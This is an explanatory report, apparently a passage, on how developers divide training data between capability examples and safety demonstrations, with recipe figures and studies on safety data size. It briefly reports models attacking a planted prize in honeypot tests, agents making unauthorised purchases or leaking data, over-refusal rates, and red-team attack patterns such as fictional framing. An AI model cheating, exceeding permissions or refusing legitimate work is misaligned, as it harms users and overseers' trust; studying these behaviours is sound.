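# How Training Data Is Divided Between Capability Examples and Safety Demonstrations

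## What safety and capability data are, and how a share is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on many texts and tasks, adjusting its internal parameters to bring its output closer to what they want. In this report, a capability example is a training item that teaches a skill, such as a solved maths problem or a completed coding task. A safety demonstration shows the model behaving safely, by refusing a request, giving limited help, or doing a task without causing harm.

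Safety data and capability data draw on the same budget of computing time and human effort. The data mixture is the set of data sources in a training stage, with the weight of each. The safety share is the part of the mixture that consists of safety data. A developer with room for one more item could add another refusal of a familiar kind of request, a safety demonstration on a kind of task that the data does not yet include, or another maths problem. Researchers disagree about which choice does the most good. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because they count shares in different units and test for different things that they all call "safety".

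### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text. The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. Many recipes then add mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective set of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, credits a specialised data mix late in pretraining with gains on many benchmarks.

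Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to a curated set of prompts. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the better one, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for doing this. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself and a reward scores each attempt. An RL environment consists of the task, its prompt, any tools and the scoring method.

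The two sorts of data look quite different from one stage to the next, as these invented examples show.

| Stage | Capability example | Safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page that explains how to solve quadratic equations | A forum thread in which someone wants help with a phishing email and the others explain why they will not write it |
| Mid-training | A textbook chapter with twenty worked equations | A document that sets out a harmful request, reasons about who would suffer, and ends in a refusal |
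| SFT | A request for code that removes duplicates from a list, with working code as the response | A request for a phishing email, with a response that declines and offers to explain how to spot one |
| Preference training | Two solutions to one equation, with a label on the correct one | Two responses to the phishing request, with a label on the refusal |
| RL | A program with a failing test; full reward if the model's repair passes | A server with a full disk; full reward only if the model frees space and leaves the backups intact |

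The mid-training row resembles the method in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), in which the base model writes structured documents and reasoning traces for both safety prompts and ordinary prompts. Synthetic document fine-tuning also uses machine-written documents, but it aims to change what a model knows or expects. The preference row follows *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), where a harmful prompt yields a training pair when the model has produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. A prompt that the model always refuses yields no pair, even if the developer has many copies of it.

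Safety can improve at one of these stages and decline at a later one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released saved copies from successive stages. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch for ordinary instruction following, the rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose after preference training, and was 3.9% after RL. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, it was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% after RL. The copies differ in both training data and objective, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changed the rate. The changes are still a good reason to ask which stage a safety share refers to.

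### Three things that go by the name of safety

The oldest sense of safety is refusing harmful requests. If a user asks for a phishing email or a poison recipe, the model should decline, or decline the dangerous part and help with the rest. Most well-known safety datasets concern such refusals, as do most well-known tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals.

Safety has a second sense when the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a job. The request is legitimate, but the way the model does the work can be dangerous. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of safety into risk avoidance, or staying out of situations known to be dangerous, and risk handling, or coping when something goes wrong anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account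 of the model's training and evaluations, describes a test of this kind. OpenAI placed its models in realistic email, browsing and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and made sure that each task could be completed safely. Without a written policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Refusing such a task would not count as success, so a demonstration of this kind of safety has to show the job being completed.

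The remaining sense of safety is that the model should not misbehave on its own initiative, meaning that it should not deliberately take an unethical route to its goal without being asked to cause harm. Developers test for this with honeypot evaluations, which offer an apparent chance to cheat. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the prize in the test infrastructure around the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measures "misuse robustness" and "self-initiated risky behavior" separately. The line between carelessness and misconduct is not always sharp, since an agent that works around an access warning to finish a legitimate task could count as either.

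Good results on one of these may not carry over to another, and sometimes not even to a different format within the same sense. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models matched versions of each request, first in plain chat and then with tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The lowest figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, since the tool versions also named the tools explicitly. The five models are small or mid-sized, but *Refuses in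 Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports the same sort of failure in current frontier models when they control robots.

Those results concern finished models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) deals more directly with training data. It describes training models only on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, and then checking whether they still called a tool on harmful requests. The refusal training carried over to tool calls in three combinations of model and recipe. In others the result was inconclusive, and each combination had a single run.

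In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give reasons to doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests also keeps it from misbehaving. They argue that standard safety training mostly uses short prompts and compares short written answers to them, while an agent receives long streams of messages and files, builds complex actions from simple ones, and responds to feedback as it goes. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which ordinary preference-based training repaired a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but left it misaligned in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not establish how large the difference is in general. Even so, it makes "more safety data" an incomplete description of a recipe unless the description also specifies which sense of safety the data demonstrates,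 and whether it does so in words or in actions.

### Counting the share

Take a fine-tuning set of 100,000 items. Suppose 5,000 are safety demonstrations, mostly short refusals of about 300 tokens, and 95,000 are capability examples, with long worked solutions of about 6,000 tokens. Counted in examples, the safety share is 5%. Counted in tokens, it is

5,000 × 300 ÷ (5,000 × 300 + 95,000 × 6,000) = 1.5 million ÷ 571.5 million ≈ 0.26%.

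The two figures describe the same data but differ by a factor of nineteen. The developer would need 100,000 safety demonstrations, more than the number of capability examples, to reach 5% of the tokens at these lengths.

Such a gap appears in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports an Amazon SFT mixture by both examples and tokens. Maths and coding-agent data made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the training tokens. The training tokens exclude user messages, system instructions and tool output, which the model is not trained to produce, leaving 27.0 billion of the set's 44.5 billion tokens. The paper recommends reporting both measures, because example counts show how varied the data is, while token counts come closer to how much training the model receives.

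It is less clear whether the share of examples or the share of tokens matters more for a model's behaviour. If the training code averages its error over all the tokens in a batch, a 6,000-token solution counts twenty times as much as a 300-token refusal. If it first averages within each item, the two count equally. Developers can also give whole domains or single examples more or less weight, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes, so an item's influence can differ from its share in either unit. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on a reasoning model, says that balancing by examples was important. Science and coding dominated the tokens as a result, and general helpfulness and safety data made up only 2% of them, but the report says this did no harm to helpfulness or safety in practice. This evidence comes from one developer's experience with one model, without a controlled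 comparison.

RL data needs other units, such as environments or prompts per batch. Prompts per batch is more informative, because two safety environments out of forty may supply 1% or 20% of the prompts in each batch, depending on how often the developer samples from them. Space in a batch is also limited. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a model trained with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 attempts per sample, notes that as the number of environments grows, each domain adds only a few samples to any batch and its learning signal weakens. The model may also learn nothing from a prompt in the batch. Chang and colleagues drop RL prompts that the model already solves, and similar reasoning applies to a harmful request that it already refuses on every attempt.

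Safety's weight in the reward can be even harder to express as a percentage. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, a response that breaks the safety policy receives the minimum reward, whatever its other merits. Microsoft AI adopted this rule after an audit in which the model that predicts human preferences gave 87.8% of the non-compliant responses at least 3 out of 5. With scores that high, a simple weighted average could have left unsafe answers with a positive reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) instead scores responses to harmful prompts for harmlessness and responses to all other prompts for completing the task, so the weight of safety depends on the mix of prompts.

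The share also depends on what a developer counts as safety data, so two developers could both report 5% for rather different kinds of data. Microsoft AI includes borderline prompts, which touch a sensitive subject but deserve an answer, and takes some of these from its capability data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) classifies both adversarial prompts and data that teaches the model what to say about its own identity as safety data.

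### What the tests measure

An in-distribution test uses material of the same kind as the training data, such as new prompts from the same collection. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses material of a different kind, though how different varies. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. The source of those attacks was new, but the basic situation was the same. The honeypot test is less like the training data, since OpenAI built no training environments to resemble it. But the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere, so the test checks whether the model applies what it learned there in an unfamiliar setting.

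Whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the training data's task coverage, meaning the range of tasks, formats, tools, languages and roles that the data includes. Adding ten new kinds of task to the safety data will probably improve results on those ten, but they are then in-distribution. To show that variety teaches something general, researchers have to test the model on a kind of task that the training data doesn't include.

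Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful or jailbreak prompts that the model complies with. Lower is better, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, such as refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this problem to safety training, which can teach a model to refuse too broadly, including harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones.

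The attack success rate can be misleading on its own because it doesn't measure how often a model refuses safe prompts. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method for resisting attacks spread over several turns of conversation. As the researchers increased the method's strength on Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success fell from 31.3% to 23.6%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 12% to 48%, compared with about 5% for the original model.

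Over-refusal rates depend on the test questions and on what counts as a refusal. XSTest consists of safe questions that contain alarming words, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found consistently more over-refusal on it than on everyday user queries. The paper also counted partial refusals, which a stricter definition would leave out. The downside of refusing is easier to see with agents, because they either complete the task or don't. If an agent notices an attack and simply stops, *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of agents under attack, counts both the attack and the task as failed.

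## What published training recipes spend on safety

When developers count safety data separately, it makes up about 1% to 12% of their examples for SFT or preference training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable figures for their leading models, so the evidence comes mainly from developers that release their models' parameters or describe their training in detail.

The table compares the figures. The two oldest recipes are Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Tülu 3 (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The others come from *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of Ai2 models, and from the June 2026 reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. The shares for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra come from adding up the developers' counts for each dataset.

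| Recipe and stage | What counts as safety | Unit | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, experiment on adding safety data | Safety data at the largest setting | Examples | About 0.1 million of 1.0 million | 10% |
| Tülu 3, SFT | Three safety datasets | Examples | About 110,000 of 939,000 | 12% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | The same three datasets | Examples, including repeated prompts | 89,642 of 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
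| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | The same three datasets | Prompts | 11,881 of 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | The same three datasets | Examples | 110,295 of 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training | The same three datasets | Prompts | 26,671 of 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SFT | Safety data in seven languages | Examples available, for datasets of stated size | About 135,000 of 9.0 million | 1.5% |
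| MAI-Thinking-1, SFT | General helpfulness and safety combined | Samples, by weight | Not given | 33% |
| MAI-Thinking-1, SFT | General helpfulness and safety combined | Tokens, by weight | Not given | 2% |

### The same safety data in a larger mixture

In 2023, Meta's researchers measured the effect of adding safety data to Llama 2 by keeping about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and adding safety examples in steps, up to about 0.1 million. A year later, the Llama 3 team reported that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data than bigger ones to become comparably safe. If that holds generally, a developer can't just copy the proportion used for a model of a different size. Meta's breakdown of the Llama 3 supervised fine-tuning data has no separate category for safety, though, so the proportions are unknown.

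Safety examples made up about 12% of Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the SFT mixture that Ai2 built from Tülu 3 for its next models, which is almost the same size at 939,104 prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat and tool use, has nearly as many safety examples as Tülu 3, but its whole mixture is more than twice as large, so safety's share fell to 5.1%.

Much of the added material teaches skills. Olmo 3 Instruct's mixture includes 310,572 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 227,579 examples of tool use and 159,882 logic puzzles. The safety data still comes from the same three collections of chat prompts. One of them, CoCoNot, contains requests that a model should decline for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. The other two, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, contain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them.

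The capability data thus grew to cover more kinds of tasks, most obviously tool use, while the safety data covered much the same ones as before. The tool-use data includes some refusals, for cases where the model lacks the information or tools a task requires, but Ai2 doesn't classify these as safety data. The safety category contains no examples of an agent avoiding damage while completing a legitimate task.

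Ai2 also reused Tülu 3's safety prompts for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and responses for them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) appears to reuse the Olmo 3 post-training data for a model with a different architecture. Its developers had not yet studied how the new architecture affected safety.

### What the counts represent

Safety's 4.0% share of the Olmo 3 Think mixture counts each repeat of a prompt as a separate example. The largest dataset in the mixture has 752,997 maths examples, but each problem appears about 16 times with different solutions, so there are about 47,000 distinct problems. If each of those problems counted once, safety's share would be 5.7%. Ai2 repeated many coding and science prompts in the same way, so counting distinct prompts across the whole mixture would raise the share further.

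For each prompt in the Think preference data, Ai2 took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The method relies on the larger model's responses being better overall. Ai2 also used it for safety prompts, so a pair may contrast good reasoning with poor reasoning instead of a refusal with a harmful answer. The 5.9% is the share of prompts that come from safety datasets, and the share of pairs that demonstrate safe behaviour may be lower.

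Olmo 3's RL data has no safety category. Its 104,869 prompts for the Think models and 171,950 for the Instruct models fall under instruction following, maths, coding and general chat. Some of the chat prompts may touch on safety, but Ai2 doesn't report how many.

These shares are poor predictors of how safe the models are. Olmo 3 Think 7B, with a 4.0% safety share in SFT, reached 65.8 after SFT on Ai2's combined safety score, where higher is better. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, with a 5.1% share, reached 89.5. The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and so learned from both sets of safety data, and because only Think reasons at length before answering. In a separate run, Ai2 continued RL on the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, using the same data. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, even though no category of that data was meant to teach safety.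 Ai2 does not explain the rise.

#### Translated examples in Nemotron 3 Ultra

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA started with 45,000 English safety examples from an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super. To create them, it had matched each prompt to a policy on how to respond, then had a model write reasoning and a response that followed the policy. NVIDIA translated these examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To check the translations, it translated them back into English and discarded the roughly 10% to 15% in each language whose meaning had drifted too far from the original.

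That should have left roughly 40,000 examples per language, but NVIDIA kept only about 15,000 of each. Together with the English originals, this gives

45,000 + 6 × 15,000 = 135,000.

Translation tripled the size of the safety set and may well make the model safer in those six languages. But every translated request already existed in English, so the additional 90,000 examples add no new tasks, tools or roles.

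*Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists about 3.7 million maths examples, 3.5 million for competitive programming, 1.2 million for hardware design, 370,000 for work in a computer terminal, 100,000 for programming graphics processors and 21,700 for online research. Adding the safety data brings the total to about 9.03 million examples, of which 1.5% are for safety. With only the English safety examples, the share would be 0.5%. NVIDIA gives no total for several other kinds of data, such as science, chat and software engineering, and including them would lower both percentages.

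The 1.5% is safety's share of the data NVIDIA had available. Its share in training can differ, because developers often repeat a small dataset several times and use only part of a large one. If NVIDIA had used each safety example four times and every other example once, safety would have made up 5.7% of the examples in training. The report gives no sampling weights alongside the counts, so the real figure could be higher or lower than 1.5%. Safety's share of the RL stage is also unclear, since it is one of more than a dozen kinds of environment and has no stated count.

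#### Samples and tokens in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI does publish weights, for the SFT stage in which it merges three specialist models into one.

| Kind of data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic work | 11% | 9% |
| General helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

These figures imply that the average STEM or coding sample was about 26 times as long as the average helpfulness or safety sample. Safety alone must make up less than 33% of samples and 2% of tokens, but it's impossible to say how much less. The specialist model behind the helpfulness and safety category also learned instruction following, honesty and writing style.

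Microsoft AI came to prefer balancing by number of samples while repeatedly adjusting its mixture for reasoning, agentic and general abilities. NVIDIA instead set targets in tokens for the specialist model that taught Nemotron 3 Ultra science, maths and coding, because response lengths varied so much between sources. Each choice may have suited its purpose, but the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly.

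Microsoft AI divides its safety prompts into two classes, harmful and borderline. Harmful prompts ask for something that its policy wholly or partly forbids. The model should refuse them entirely, or decline the unsafe part and offer a safe alternative. It should give useful help within limits on borderline prompts, without hedging or refusing. The harmful prompts come from human testers and from automated attacks, which range from fixed templates to programs that revise their wording in response to the model's replies.

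The company says on its product page that it treats both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects in the same reinforcement learning loop. It does not give the ratio of harmful to borderline prompts, which may matter as much as their total. Two recipes with equal safety shares could make a model more or less likely to refuse, depending on whether their safety examples were mostly refusals or mostly careful answers.

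After SFT, a short final stage of RL improves safety and style and reduces over-refusal. The proportions probably reverse in this stage. Microsoft AI based it on its helpfulness and safety training and kept only "a small proportion" of STEM and coding data, because performance on complex reasoning slowly declined without it. At this stage a developer has to decide how much capability data is needed to preserve skill, rather than how much safety data to include, as in SFT. A single safety share for all of MAI-Thinking-1's training would hide that difference.

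### How developers choose the share

Ai2 relied partly on ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and measure the effect. For Olmo 3 Think, it added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a base of 100,000 reasoning examples and trained a model on the result. Adding safety data raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from a chat-quality test, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0, while one coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7.

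A similar experiment for Olmo 3 Instruct was less favourable. The average fell from 29.0 to 27.0 with safety data, the worst result among the eight categories that Ai2 tried, and the coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Neither comparison included a safety benchmark, so they show roughly how much safety data reduces skill but not how much it improves safety. Nearly half the examples in both mixtures also concerned safety, compared with about 5% in the data Ai2 eventually used, so a large loss in these experiments doesn't imply a noticeable one at the smaller share.

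Ai2 generally found that each dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so it kept at least part of every dataset it had tested. This finding supports including safety data but doesn't determine how much to include. The final share seems to depend a good deal on which datasets already existed and how large they were.

For preference training, Ai2 compared an even random sample of the available prompts with nine mixtures that its researchers had designed from experience and earlier experiments. The designed mixtures did better. Ai2 also varied the total amount of data, because more preference training improved results only up to a point, which differed between tasks. Adding more coding prompts made coding scores worse. The content of a preference pair can matter more than its subject, so a larger share of safety prompts would not necessarily make a model safer. Ai2 also chose between versions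 of the model partly through informal conversations, which it calls "vibe tests".

Microsoft AI used public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and human evaluations to adjust its SFT mixture. It also used red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, to decide what to add to the safety data. Over fifteen rounds, internal testers tried more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. Each scenario lasted five to ten turns so testers could keep pushing after a first refusal.

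Most of the successful attacks followed six patterns, including fictional framing, false professional credentials and gradual escalation from an innocent start. Microsoft AI concluded that these patterns were a more lasting weakness than any individual prompt, and now checks whether new safety data covers them. For example, when testers repeatedly obtained self-harm content by asking for fiction, the team collected such cases and expanded them into data for both SFT and RL.

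Across the highest-priority problems, the rate of successful attacks fell by roughly 22% between the versions before these repairs and the final candidate, including drops of about 44% for jailbreaks and 20% for mental health. Microsoft AI was also refining its policies during this period, so the new data may not explain the whole decline. Still, the method adds examples where the current model fails, which a fixed collection of prompts cannot do.

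A separate Microsoft red team found that the model was also vulnerable to an automated attack that tries many wordings and develops the most promising ones. In response, Microsoft AI built a system that generates harmful scenarios, rewrites them in many ways and refines them until the current model reliably fails. These failures became training data. The amount of such data depends on how often the model fails and how hard the developer looks for failures, so a developer can't set a sensible amount in advance.

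Red-teaming can only help correct the gaps that its tests cover. Microsoft AI's internal tests were mainly in English and did not include agents with tools. They could show that the data needed more examples of fictional framing, but not that it needed examples of an agent handling a customer's files safely.

### What developers leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the safety of their models at length in system cards and model cards. These include test results and some training methods, but not how many safety demonstrations a model learned from, how heavily they were weighted, or how many RL environments concerned safety. For example, Anthropic described a gap in the coverage of its safety data for Claude 4 without saying what share of the training data was for safety.

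Readers also can't infer the amount of safety data from test results. In Microsoft AI's own tests with jailbreaks that adapt to the model or unfold over several turns, MAI-Thinking-1 complied 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The results for Claude and GPT include the effect of any filters their providers apply around the model. Similar rates could therefore come from quite different amounts of safety data, or from protection outside the model.

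Some safety work would not show up in safety's share of the training data even if a developer published everything. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models, gives an example from pretraining. The developers had a language model rate 700,000 web documents for toxicity and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then set aside every document the classifier scored above 3 on a five-point scale, which came to 2.9 million documents and about 3 billion of 320 billion tokens. The filtering took effort and changed what the models learned, but it added no safety demonstrations.

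*State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), on a coding model from the technology company Infosys, describes similar work at a later stage. Other models checked the coding model's machine-written training examples for safety as well as correctness and relevance. An example that passes is still a capability example, so a count of safety data doesn't include this work.

Readers also can't infer the share of training data devoted to safety from public commitments to safety research, because those commitments cover a separate budget. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Such research might use the computing power to study how models work or to test new ways of supervising them, without adding any examples to a product's training data.

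## The view that a small share of safety data is enough

On one view, the 1% to 12% of examples that published recipes devote to safety is already plenty. Pretraining data includes crime reports, poison warnings, content rules and many conversations in which someone turns down a request, so a pretrained model can already recognise a harmful request and write a refusal. It lacks only the habit of refusing harmful requests, which a few good demonstrations can establish. Most of the examples can then go to skills, which take far more practice.

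"Small" can describe either the number of safety examples or their proportion of a mixture. A thousand demonstrations is a small number even if they make up an entire training stage, while 1% of a mixture of ten million examples is a hundred thousand. Much of the evidence supports the claim that a small number is enough, but doesn't show that a small proportion is.

### From a few hundred demonstrations to a thousand

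In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, making safety data 0.5% to 9% of the mixture. The safety prompts came from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 wrote safe responses to them, mostly refusals, which the researchers checked by hand. They then fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A share of about 3%, or a few hundred examples, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as one about killing weeds.

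*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports much the same pattern in newer models trained on this kind of data. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted 75%. But over-refusal also rose above 20%.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that reason at length before answering. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. For each one, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about a written safety policy and produced an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories of harm until 1,000 remained.

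They fine-tuned five "R1-distilled" models on these examples. DeepSeek had trained these models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate R1's reasoning, and they were much less safe than ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. After fine-tuning, the average proportion of safe responses across four tests rose from 54% to 94%.

The average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. The 7B model lost 3.0 points and the 32B model gained 1.3. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because one benchmark has only 30 problems, so two more wrong answers on it lower a model's average by 1.3 points.

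Wang and colleagues also compared their dataset, STAR-1, with SafeChain, an earlier collection of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. Going from 1,000 SafeChain examples to all 40,000 raised the safety score by 5 points on the 1.5B model and 4 points on the 7B model. Replacing the 1,000 SafeChain examples with 1,000 from STAR-1 raised the scores by 24 and 26 points, respectively. These results are good evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number, but weaker evidence that a small share of safety data is enough, because this training stage used only safety data.

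### What the model already knows

If pretraining supplies most of what a refusal requires, a model with no safety training should be able to refuse once something prompts it to. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma by starting the model's answer to a harmful request with a few words such as "I cannot" and letting the model continue. The rate of harmful answers fell. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the harmful content requested, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining.

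Other evidence comes from restoring safety that a model has partly lost. Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that a few safety examples can restore them. Ten brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Adding a fixed opening phrase, with no further training, also restored some refusals. The phrase contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

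Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the safety data to a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They selected it from 256 candidates and repeated it for ten epochs. The table shows its effect on three models that they had first corrupted with 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

| Model | Attack success before corruption | After corruption | After training on one safety example |
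|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

Each model returned to roughly its own original level, or slightly better. The single example seems to have restored whatever safety the developer had already trained in, and it did little to improve models whose original safety was weak. Experiments of this kind therefore show how little data a model needs to recover a response, which may be weak evidence of how much it needs to learn one. Bianchi and colleagues' result is more relevant to learning, because they started from models without safety training.

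The experiment with opening words is also a reason for caution. The researchers argue that safety training tends to exploit the same shortcut, mainly changing the first few words of an answer. A few demonstrations may be enough to change an opening phrase, but a model trained this way would be vulnerable to any attack that gets it past those words.

### What happens as the amount changes

If a few demonstrations are enough, adding many more should make little difference. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper on tools that use a model's internal activity to improve its training, tests this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Alpaca examples and different amounts of WildJailbreak safety data, balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

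| Safety examples added | Safety share of examples | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.0% | 3.5% | 79.0 |
| 8,000 | 14% | 22.0% | 34.5% | 73.7 |
| 40,000 | 44% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 76.1 |
| 120,000 | 71% | 21.0% | 21.5% | 82.6 |
| 200,000 | 80% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 82.7 |
| 4,000, plus 4,000 written to fill gaps | 14% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.0 |

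The first 8,000 examples produced nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and using 25 times as many did not lower it further. But the larger amounts cut refusals of harmless prompts from 34.5% to 19.0%. The additional data apparently helped the model learn when it should answer.

The last row suggests that a developer can get much of this benefit without the additional data. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, and had a language model write examples that did. With 4,000 of these, the model classified prompts almost as well overall as with 120,000 ordinary safety examples. With 4,000 safety examples written without targeting those features, it did about as well as with 8,000 ordinary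 ones. All the test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the comparison does not show how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, make a similar case with a wider set of tests. They argue that models know from pretraining what harmful content looks like, and that safety data should show them where the boundary lies. Their dataset has 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They compared it with all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak. A Llama 3.1 model trained on the small dataset gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and refused 27.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.8% and 28.5% when trained on WildJailbreak. The small dataset also did better overall on Qwen3.5-9B.

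Still, the results behind these averages varied widely between tests. On XSTest, the Llama model trained on the small dataset refused 34.8% of the safe questions, compared with 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak. The small dataset did much better on FalseReject, another test of over-refusal, where the figures were 10.5% and 48.7%. Li and colleagues based their method of writing borderline prompts on the one used to create FalseReject, which may explain part of that advantage.

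#### When more safety data makes a model less safe

A small share can also do harm if the examples are poor. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including school maths, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task. After training on the tasks alone, Llama3-8B-Instruct had an average attack success rate of 20.2%. Adding random examples from the Aegis safety dataset reduced this to 7.5%, but random examples from another safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%. The researchers suspect that many BeaverTails examples are noisy or of low quality.

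Their own method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. For each harmful prompt, it uses the model's internal activity to measure how strongly the model's answer and the dataset's safe answer each resemble a refusal. It then selects the prompts with the largest gap between the two. When examples chosen this way made up the same 1% share, attack success was 13.7% for BeaverTails and 4.3% for Aegis.

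The researchers then varied the proportion of safety data while training on school maths. A little Aegis data cut attack success sharply, but in some cases a larger proportion raised it again. They suggest the model may have overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. With BeaverTails, safety worsened as the proportion grew. Where safety improved, the models generally refused more harmless prompts too. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning can make a model reject harmless queries.

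#### The same safety data among more general data

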